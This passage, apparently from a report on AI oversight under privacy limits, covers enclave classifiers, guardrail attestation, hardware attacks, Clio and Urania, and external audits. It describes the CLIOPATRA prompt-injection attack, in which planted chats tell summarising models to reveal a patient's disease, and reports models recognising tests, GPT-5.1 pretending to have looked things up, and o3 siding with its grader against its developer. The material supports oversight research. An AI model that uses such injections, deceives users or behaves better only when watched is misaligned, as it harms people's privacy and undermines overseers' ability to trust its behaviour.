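where training sets the weights w and the number b. With 4,096 activations, a probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a model with eight billion weights needs about eight billion to process the same token. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, combines probes with ordinary classifiers and uses the most expensive checks only on suspicious exchanges. The system needed a fortieth of the computation of the team's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. Nothing in this method requires a person to see the text, so it suits an enclave well.

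Anonymous credentials can limit how many prompts someone sends. In one common design, the phone disguises a random number and sends it from an identified account to the server, which signs it without being able to read it. The phone then removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. The signed number is a token that the phone can later present to the server, which can verify the signature but can't link it to the account that obtained it. If each prompt used one token and each account could get 200 a day, an attacker with 10,000 variations of a forbidden prompt would need 50 days, or 50 accounts to finish in one day. This slows down best-of-N attacks but does nothing about an attack that takes only two well-chosen questions.

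The enclave could go further and withhold a new token after a conversation with a serious flag. Persistent attackers would gradually lose access without anyone learning who they were. But users the classifier wrongly flagged would also lose access, and no employee could look at their conversations to correct the mistake.

### Proving that a check ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) address a different problem in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A person talking to a company's AI agent on Telegram can't tell whether it really uses the safety filter the company advertises. In their system, the developer puts an openly published filter in an enclave, which records the filter's fingerprint. The developer then loads the private agent, whose inputs and answers must all pass through the filter. With each answer, the enclave can sign a statement that covers the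 filter's fingerprint, the question and the answer.

The researchers tested this by altering the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, and verification detected the change every time. In the enclave, the agent took 25% to 38% longer to write an answer and the filters took 28% to 30% longer. Producing the signed statement added about a tenth of a second. For one set of chatbot prompts, an answer with one safety check would take roughly 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole program had to fit in protected memory.

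These delays are far larger than the 1% that Hazy Research measured, but the two tests aren't comparable. Hazy Research ran a large model on long inputs inside the enclave, so the model's computation took up most of the time. Jin and colleagues used models hosted elsewhere, and their delays came from encryption and from routing network traffic through the enclave. The safety model that judged the text also ran on an outside service, so a user would still have to trust that service. The system doesn't hide the conversation from the agent's developer. Zero-knowledge proofs would need no special hardware, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts their slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

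### Why not store the activations?

An operator that can't keep prompts might want to keep the model's activations, so that it can run better probes on them when someone discovers a new kind of attack. But these lists of numbers can be enough to reconstruct the text almost completely.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from embeddings, which summarise a passage in a single list of numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for standard language models, different prompts almost certainly produce different activations, and gives a method for recovering the prompt from the activations.

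The method works because a model processes tokens from left to right, so the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. Someone with the model can try every token in the vocabulary until the activations match the stored ones, then keep that token and move on to the second position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens takes at most five million attempts, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take 50,000¹⁰⁰. The operator has the model, so it could do this to its own archive, as could a thief who stole both.

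Rounding the activations or adding noise to them would make an exact match harder, but it would also make later probes less accurate. An operator would do better to store only the probe's score, although new probes can't run on a score. Searching old conversations for a newly discovered danger therefore seems to require storing data that could reveal their contents.

### What attestation leaves open

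Attestation can show that a classifier ran, but not that it works. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their safety filter. In their test, it caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. They warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

Outsiders also can't inspect everything that Meta's attestation covers. Meta gives eligible researchers its programs, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days, but keeps its models and system prompts private, and the log contains only their fingerprints. Researchers can confirm that Meta didn't secretly give one user a different safety model from everyone else, but they can't find out what the model blocks. Auditors who reviewed the system in 2025 could not rebuild the programs exactly from the source code, so a tiny malicious change might have gone unnoticed.

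Publishing the safety model would solve one problem but let attackers try millions of prompts on their own copy, where no rate limit applies, and use only the one that worked. Jin and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could do the same with an open filter, then present misleading financial advice alongside a genuine proof. A reasonable compromise would be to let independent testers examine the private model under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement of its error rates and fingerprint.

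The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems and showed that the attack also undermined Nvidia's protections. StackWarp, an attack published in January 2026, needs no physical access. It lets anyone who controls the host computer interfere with a protected virtual machine on AMD processors, the kind Meta uses, unless the operator has installed AMD's fixes. Meta relies on guarded data centres, monitoring and anonymous routing to make such attacks harder, but does not try to resist collusion with its hardware suppliers.

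An attacker who can forge an attestation defeats both privacy and safety. The phone would send its messages to an unprotected machine, and a user who asked for proof of a safety check would receive a convincing fake. Physical access to the servers is hard for an ordinary criminal to get but easy for the company that owns them, and these systems are supposed to keep that company out.

### Scanning on the user's device

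A provider that can't read messages on its servers could check them on the phone before encryption. The best-known proposal was Apple's, announced in August 2021 to detect images of child sexual abuse. Its software would compute a fingerprint of each photo a user was about to upload to iCloud. The fingerprint would stay the same if somebody resized or slightly edited the picture, unlike an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint. The phone would compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could open the results only after about 30 matches. It could then decrypt the matching photos, have an employee check them and report the user. Critics objected at once. Apple paused the plan a month later and abandoned it in December 2022.

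*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers, argues against this kind of scanning. Unlike a wiretap, which targets a suspect, scanning on devices searches everyone and can reach files that nobody has sent. The software can look for whatever its controllers put on the list. Users can't check the list, because it contains only fingerprints of the images, and publishing the images themselves would be a crime. A government could order a company to add political pictures, and once the software is on a billion phones, the company can no longer say that it is unable to comply.

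The researchers also doubt that scanning would catch the right people. Criminals would have the scanner on their own phones and could alter an image until it was no longer flagged. Someone could also send an enemy harmless pictures designed to be flagged. Each scanner would be one more program for hackers to exploit. If a service scanned a billion images a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 1,000 false alarms daily, each of which could expose a private family photo or start an investigation of an innocent person.

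One argument for scanning is that abused children often can't report what is happening to them. A four-year-old doesn't know whom to tell, and the abuser may be a parent. A detected image is sometimes the only sign that reaches anyone outside the home. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, received 20.5 million reports in 2024, nearly all from online companies. Survivors also have a claim to privacy, because people trade pictures of their abuse for decades, and a system that completely hides those exchanges leaves survivors' privacy unprotected.

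Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that they saw no reason why scanning on devices couldn't be safe in many situations. For example, child-protection groups in several countries could each keep a list of images, and the software could search only for those on every list, so that no single government could add a target. They also argued that different harms need different measures, and that society shouldn't reject every measure because one would be dangerous.

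Using several lists is a credible safeguard against secret additions, at least where the groups are truly independent, but it doesn't stop a parliament from changing the rules later. Known images are also the easiest material to detect. Detecting new images and attempts to groom a child requires a classifier, which makes many more mistakes. At one error in 1,000, the service in the example would raise a million false alarms a day.

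Incognito Chat began with text only, so a list of known images would be useless there. A classifier in the enclave would intrude less than one on the phone, because it would see only what the user had chosen to send to the chatbot. Attackers also couldn't easily extract the classifier. Refusing a request reveals nothing to anybody, which protects privacy, but it also means nobody is alerted to a child in danger when the chatbot refuses to write a message that would help someone groom that child. If the enclave reported such requests, users would have the same reason for suspicion as with Apple's list, since they couldn't inspect the private model that decided what to report.

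### What companies must report

US law requires online providers to report the child sexual abuse material they find. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and required providers to preserve the reported material for a year. If a provider can't read conversations, usually only a user's complaint will trigger the duty.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. While Parliament was debating the bill, ministers said Ofcom would issue such an order only once suitable technology existed.

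EU law generally forbids messaging services to scan private messages without consent. A temporary exemption from 2021 let them search voluntarily for child abuse material, and as of 2025 it was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order scanning. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and would make the exemption permanent. The exemption concerns communication between people, so it is doubtful whether it would cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

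## Aggregate reports on AI use and the rare cases they miss

A provider with access to its users' conversations can study them without letting its staff read them. Software analyzes the conversations and produces a report for staff on what large numbers of people use the system for. Anthropic's Clio and Google's Urania both work this way. These reports are good at showing widespread problems, but they protect individuals partly by leaving out small groups. People planning something seriously dangerous are likely to be few, so the reports may miss them.

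### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic's system turns a sample of conversations into a report:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and notes certain attributes, called facets, such as the language and the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each description of a task into an embedding, and descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
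3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
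6. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

Clio also arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

To measure accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs, which matter most to a safety team. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of this drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

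The team also had a model check each stage for private information, meaning anything that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. It found some in about 10% of 5,000 real conversations, in 1.5% of the individual descriptions and in none of the final summaries. The model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, though none of them were designed to fool it.

### What Anthropic's safety team found

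Clio revealed abuse that could not be seen in any single conversation. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups texts by meaning, so it caught some attempts that a search for matching text would have missed.

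The safety team also used Clio to find mistakes in its classifiers. Claude rated how concerning conversations from a sample of 500,000 were, and the team looked for clusters where these ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers flagged too many conversations about job applications, network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged too few translations of sexually explicit text, and only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Because the team treated Claude's ratings as correct, the comparison could not reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers shared.

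However, Anthropic's safety runs leave out some of Clio's main privacy protections. They keep small clusters, skip the final privacy check and let a few authorised employees trace results to accounts. The successes are therefore good evidence that clustering helps a safety team, but weaker evidence that a report with the full privacy protections would. The spam network had enough accounts that it would probably have passed a size threshold anyway, but a handful of people would not have. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

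### Urania's formal guarantee

Clio's privacy depends on language models following their instructions. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give differential privacy, with its mathematical limit on any one record's influence, to a system that writes such detailed descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, solve this by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the summaries:

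1. Urania describes and embeds each conversation much as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces noisy cluster centres. The list of which conversation belongs to which cluster stays internal.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
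5. Another model writes a title and summary from those keywords alone.

The last model can't repeat a patient's name because it never receives one. Hidden instructions in a conversation can at most change that conversation's five keywords. The keyword list could itself leak private information, so Urania builds it with differential privacy or from public data. The privacy budgets for the list, the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts add up to a total ε.

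Anthropic has not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. At a total ε of 17, Urania recovered 72% of the topics in the non-private summaries. This fell to 46% at ε = 14, 27% at ε = 8 and 8% at ε = 5. Without noise, Urania recovered 91%, so most of the loss came from the noise. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

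A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries to those of a simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would penalize the loss of detail more than the judge did.

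The most worrying result for an overseer is that when ε fell from 17 to 14, Urania produced 11% fewer summaries but covered 36% fewer topics. Liu and colleagues think the private clustering may systematically exclude certain types of conversation, but they can't tell which from their evaluation.

Privacy was also tested directly, with an attack that tried to tell from the summaries whether one medical conversation had been among 100 inputs. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the case for Urania's privacy rests on the proof.

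Google has since used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. No one looked at the images or prompts. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters, left out any with fewer than 50 conversations, and reported, for example, that nearly 80% of requests linked to social media trends involved people. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, so five conversations together could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22.

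That very strong guarantee also makes the report nearly useless for finding five people who are misusing the image generator. Random sampling likewise strengthens privacy but makes attacks harder to find, because any given conversation is probably not in the sample. A study that sampled 1% of all conversations would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of five dangerous ones.

### Why small groups disappear

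Suppose a system publishes a cluster only if its size plus random noise exceeds 20. The noise follows a Laplace distribution of scale 1, which is symmetric around zero and exceeds a positive number x with probability ½·e^−x. Each user counts once, so one person changes the size by at most 1, and the rule satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1. A group of n people, with n no larger than 20, appears with probability

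P(n) = ½ · e^−(20 − n)

For larger groups, the probability is 1 − ½·e^−(n − 20).

| People in the group | Chance that the cluster appears |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 300 |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 99.7% |
| 100 | Practically certain |

A cleverer algorithm could not rescue the group of five. Let P(0) be the probability that the report shows a topic that nobody discussed. With δ = 0, each added person can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, so for any differentially private method

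P(5) ≤ e^(5ε) · P(0)

In the example, P(0) is about one in a billion, and multiplying it by e^5 gives about 1.5 in 10 million. The simple threshold already does as well as the guarantee allows.

The operator can make small groups more likely to appear only by weakening the privacy guarantee or accepting more false clusters. If the operator lowers the threshold to 5, the group of five appears half the time, but each topic that nobody discussed has a 0.34% chance of appearing. With 10,000 such topics, the report would contain about 34 empty clusters. Clio uses a fixed minimum with no noise and no formal privacy guarantee, but it hides small groups even more reliably, because a cluster below the minimum never appears.

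An overseer who knows what to look for can do better. Suppose the system counts only the people asking about one nerve agent, adds the same noise and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 2.5. It would detect a group of five 96% of the time and raise a false alarm 4% of the time. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for one topic, but across 10,000 topics it would mean about 400 false alarms. Errors by the classifier that does the counting would add more.

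Aggregate reports work well for detecting common harms, such as spam networks or a classifier that keeps blocking job applicants. They can also track a short list of known dangers if the classifiers are accurate enough. They will miss a small group doing something nobody expected. With differential privacy, this follows from the guarantee, which limits how much a few people's data can affect the report.

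Urania protects individual conversations rather than users, so one user's 100 conversations on a topic count as 100 and will almost certainly show up under this rule. This helps an overseer find a persistent attacker but weakens privacy for a patient who talks to a chatbot every day.

### Attacks on Clio's safeguards

If Clio's informal safeguards worked well enough, a provider could have detailed reports without Urania's noise. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether they do, using their own copy of Clio. Peter Kairouz also helped design Urania, so the comparison isn't disinterested.

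Researchers tested an attack on Clio by mixing an invented medical conversation into 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker submitted 49 fake chats that resembled the patient's and contained hidden instructions telling Clio's models to keep the medical details and name the disease in the summary. To hide individuals, Clio showed only clusters of at least 50 chats. The cluster therefore appeared only if the patient's chat joined the fake ones, so the attacker could tell when the attack had worked.

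The attacker named the right disease for 39% of 100 patients when Claude models ran Clio, and for 81% when Alibaba's Qwen models ran it. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22%. When the attacker answered only if a summary revealed a disease, it answered for 17% of patients with Claude, and every answer was correct.

The attack succeeded less often as the dataset grew. In tests with Claude where the attacker knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease for 26% of patients when the dataset held 1,000 chats, 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Even in the largest test, the few answers the attack produced were all correct.

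The attack extracted a disease from 163 clusters across four families of models, and the model running Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that the symptoms were generic.

Urania did better, although Annamalai and colleagues tested it only at very weak privacy settings. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. The noise sometimes made Urania name an unrelated disease, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. But with Qwen, every answer was still correct at ε = 50.

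### Anthropic's response

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use Clio, which it later renamed Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, the company published clusters from three studies by outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these clusters and failed, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

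Anthropic considered whether an attacker could plant fake conversations and judged this possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes a study's time window only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to attack or what question the researchers were asking. The fake conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers and their acquaintances may know the study's design, and that malicious actors already send AI services huge numbers of conversations.

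The Imperial team worked from finished clusters, so its audit doesn't settle this dispute. Sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study used 1% of conversations, an attacker would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and the victim's conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included. An attack on one chosen person therefore looks impractical. An attacker who would accept any victim has better odds, and the informal safeguards put no firm limit on what that attacker could learn.

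Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, mainly to avoid identifying the tools people use. A higher minimum would also make planting harder, but it would hide more small groups from the outside researchers who read the reports.

### What a minimum size removes

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured a simpler kind of leak, in which a summary copies text directly from a conversation. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted canaries, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in many of them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters whose conversations contained any. Clio's instructions forbid such copying, so the result shows the risk of careless designs more than it tests Clio.

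Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. The leaks stopped. He didn't test the two defences separately, and the software was designed to recognise the canaries, so it may explain most of the improvement. It would not catch a description such as "the only dentist in the village".

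The minimum size reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The remaining clusters held 93% of the planted canaries, which suggests that they held most of the conversations too. Someone who measured the loss by counting conversations would therefore hardly notice the missing clusters.

### From a report to individual conversations

A provider can recover some of the lost detail in two stages. An aggregate report shows where there may be a problem, and a few authorised people then read selected conversations under conditions fixed in advance. Anthropic already does something like this. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that when a study finds violations of the company's rules, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its safety team. In the cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe, designated staff read flagged conversations in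 a secure environment, and Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone because of a cluster.

Someone has to read a few of the conversations because the reports can contain errors their readers can't see. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The instructions for writing cluster titles also slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm, so a cluster of quite ordinary conversations may get an alarming title.

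The provider needs to set the conditions for reading a cluster's conversations before anyone sees the report, or staff could treat any interesting cluster as a reason to read them. For example, it could require that the suspected harm fall into a serious category and that two people from different teams approve. Reviewers would first read 20 random conversations without names. If none were harmful, the harmful share of the cluster would very probably be below 14%, and they would stop. If most were harmful, they could ask for the account details. The provider would log every access and publish how often it had opened a cluster and how often the suspicion had proved correct.

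If the report came from Urania, the privacy that remains after the second stage would differ from person to person:

- A person whose conversation the reviewers read has no differential privacy against them. Only the access rules, the law and the reviewers' discretion still offer protection.
- A person in an opened cluster whose conversation stays unread is still exposed if the reviewers see the list of accounts, because the list shows what that person asked about.
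- A person outside the opened clusters keeps the full guarantee, even against the reviewers. Without that person's conversation, the text they read would be the same, and the report would change only within the limits set by ε.

The guarantee protects everyone from disclosure to the public as long as the provider publishes nothing from the second stage. It would not cover a detailed published account of a banned user. The provider must also keep the original conversations, linked to accounts, until the reviewers have finished, so this approach doesn't work for customers with zero data retention. Clio already excludes those customers.

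The second stage also can't begin if the report shows nothing. Investigating a group of five would then require another trigger, such as an outside tip or a classifier that follows single accounts over time. Anthropic instead runs Clio without size thresholds for its safety staff and keeps the thresholds for everyone else. The safety staff might then find the five, but users have to trust Anthropic's internal controls, because no mathematical guarantee limits what those employees can learn.

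## Outside audits and evaluations that depend on private data

Anthropic's safety staff can look at the small groups that Clio hides from everyone else, but nobody outside the company can check what they find. Outside auditors and evaluators have this problem with every AI company. Much of the best evidence about a model is in users' conversations and the company's own records, which are confidential for different reasons.

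### Why evaluators want real conversations

Evaluators mostly use prompts that they or a model wrote for the purpose. These tend to be short and tidy, with one obvious problem each. A real user may paste in half a spreadsheet, change the subject twice, and mention only in the tenth message that the medicine they asked about is for a child.

Models can also often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will be too favourable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*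 (2026) gives this as one reason that testing a finished model from outside is not enough.

*Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to keep models from recognizing tests by building the tests from ChatGPT traffic. They took conversations with identifying details removed, cut off the last answer and had a newer model write its own. Another model then checked the new answers for deception and other misconduct. Because nearly everything in the prompts came from real use, they contained little that would reveal a test.

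The approach revealed a behaviour that nobody had designed a test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then acted as if it had looked something up, because a fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. According to OpenAI, this accounted for most of the deceptive behaviour it measured in the model after release.

Replaying old conversations is an imperfect way to test a new model. An older model wrote the earlier answers, so the test doesn't show how the new one would respond after its own mistakes. Agents are harder to test this way because a website or a folder of files may have changed since the original conversation. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) have no stored conversations to replay.

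Detecting rare problems also takes a lot of data. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI receives that many in well under a minute, but an outside evaluator has to find volunteers. For the WildChat dataset, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats, and collected a million conversations. People who know that strangers will read their chats probably ask their most sensitive questions elsewhere.

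### What redaction removes

A company could share conversations after removing names and other identifying details. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds such details in text and is small enough to run on a laptop. It covers eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports what share of the private text the filter found (recall) and what share of the text it marked was private (precision).

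| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, with labelling errors corrected | 98% | 97% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code, corrected | 97% | 75% |
| Medical and legal questions | 80% | 41% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples | 96% | 96% |
| Short artificial examples that first state what the private item is | 86% | 95% |
| The private item alone, without any context | 58% | 82% |

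The low precision on medical and legal questions is partly due to the dataset, which counts only the questioner's own details as private. The recall figures are more worrying. Even at 98% recall, the filter would leave about 40,000 private tokens readable in 100,000 conversations containing 20 each. It missed more than half of the private material in addresses, even when the wording made clear that an address would follow. Recall on examples of this kind was 96% in English but only 72% in Turkish and Indonesian, so people writing in those two languages would get much less protection than those writing in English.

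The filter can also remove too much. In a sample email that OpenAI published to demonstrate it, the filter masks the sender's name and phone number, but also a product's launch date. From the redacted email, an evaluator could not check whether an assistant had put the launch in the right week of a calendar. The model card warns that excess redaction can remove context needed for auditing.

Some of the details removed to protect privacy determine whether an answer was safe. A date of birth may show that the user is 14, and a home address may suggest that a question about somebody's daily routine is related to stalking. A placeholder in place of a name may also reveal to a model that it is being tested, which defeats the purpose of using real conversations.

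Software can avoid some of this damage by replacing each detail with a realistic made-up one. It can use the same false name throughout a conversation and shift all the dates by the same number of days, so the intervals between them stay correct. But the filter leaves a person's illness, job and family quarrels in the text, and someone who knows the person might recognise them. OpenAI warns against treating the filter's output as anonymous, so evaluators who read redacted conversations still need rules about access.

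### Whose secrets are they?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need much more than the ability to send prompts. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor who can only send prompts may find a failure but will struggle to explain it or estimate how many others remain. For example, some models passed unlearning tests while retaining the knowledge they were supposed to have lost.

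Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, also wants access to the training process. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises Apollo's proposal, under which outsiders would test intermediate versions of a model, read training data and transcripts, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, an earlier version of OpenAI's o3 sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. Testing only the later version would not have revealed this increase.

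Users' privacy is a good reason to withhold some of this material but has little to do with the rest.

| What an auditor may ask for | Users' data in it | The company's own reasons for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Only what the model has memorised | Theft, copying and misuse |
| The model's reasoning on the auditor's own prompts | Almost none | Competitors could train on it |
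| Internal test results and safety documents | Usually none | Trade secrets, bad publicity |
| Transcripts from training | Some, if users wrote the prompts | Training methods |
| Customers' conversations | A great deal | Business relationships |

A company can have good reasons to limit outside access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that training an advanced model costs tens of millions of dollars, so a leak of the weights would be expensive, and that theft of the weights would also raise national security concerns. But a company that cites its users' privacy when it withholds an internal test report is probably protecting itself. One way to check is to ask whether the company could hand over the material if every user agreed.

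METR, an independent evaluator, used its own software tasks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) discloses that it signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The materials METR lists include no customer conversations.

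Evaluators also have data to keep private. Sending test questions to a model over the internet reveals them to the company, which could train its next model on them, so deleting the logs helps oversight in this case. Companies have promised not to keep such questions, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes zero data retention (ZDR) as an option for outside testers.

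### Queries on data the auditor never sees

An auditor can learn something from private records without receiving a copy. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has developed software called PySyft for this since 2017. A typical remote query works like this:

1. The company gives the auditor invented records in the same format as the real ones.
2. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the invented records.
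3. The company reads the program and decides whether to allow it.
4. If it agrees, it runs the program on the real records and returns only the result.

A program that counts conversations of a certain kind runs at normal speed on the company's own machines, regardless of the size of the model used in those conversations. Most of the extra work is in step 3, because somebody has to make sure the result can't reveal a person's data. Differential privacy can help with this, within the limits of the privacy budget.

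The auditor has to trust the company to run the approved program on complete and genuine records. The auditor could partly check this by opening 200 ordinary accounts, using the same unusual phrase in one conversation on each, and later asking how many conversations contain that phrase. An answer of 150 would show that records were missing. The company would have to agree to such tests in general without learning the phrase in advance, which is difficult when it reads every program.

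When an auditor queries data remotely, the company learns exactly what the auditor is looking for and can prepare for it. To keep each side's information secret from the other, OpenMined combined PySyft with a trusted execution environment (TEE) in a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The transfer and computation took 71 seconds, according to MINT Research, but the model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test set was five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not protect any confidential material. It mainly showed that two organisations could connect their systems.

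### Tests in sealed hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect such a test to the model that customers use. The company puts its weights into an enclave, and the auditor adds the test questions and the program that scores the answers. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program. If the company also serves the model from an enclave, customers can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the statement. The researchers built a prototype and ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model, so they did not test it with secret weights.

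Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, describes a similar arrangement it is developing with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Google DeepMind and its partners were the first to use such an arrangement with a company's confidential model, in a pilot announced on 27 August 2026. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

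Agreeing on the code was the difficult part. An enclave protects both sides only if each knows that the other's program can't send secrets out, but Google didn't want to reveal how it runs its model, and evaluators may not want to reveal how they grade. MINT Research describes a compromise in which each side breaks its program into very small pieces and hides some of them. The hidden pieces may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can access the network, so an evaluator can approve code it can't fully read. Once both sides had approved the code, the encrypted weights and questions went into the enclave, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test.

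The researchers put the extra computing time at under 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of its chips, not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. The model also had to fit on a single H100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. The largest models need many processors, and the researchers' next goal is to run the method on a group of them.

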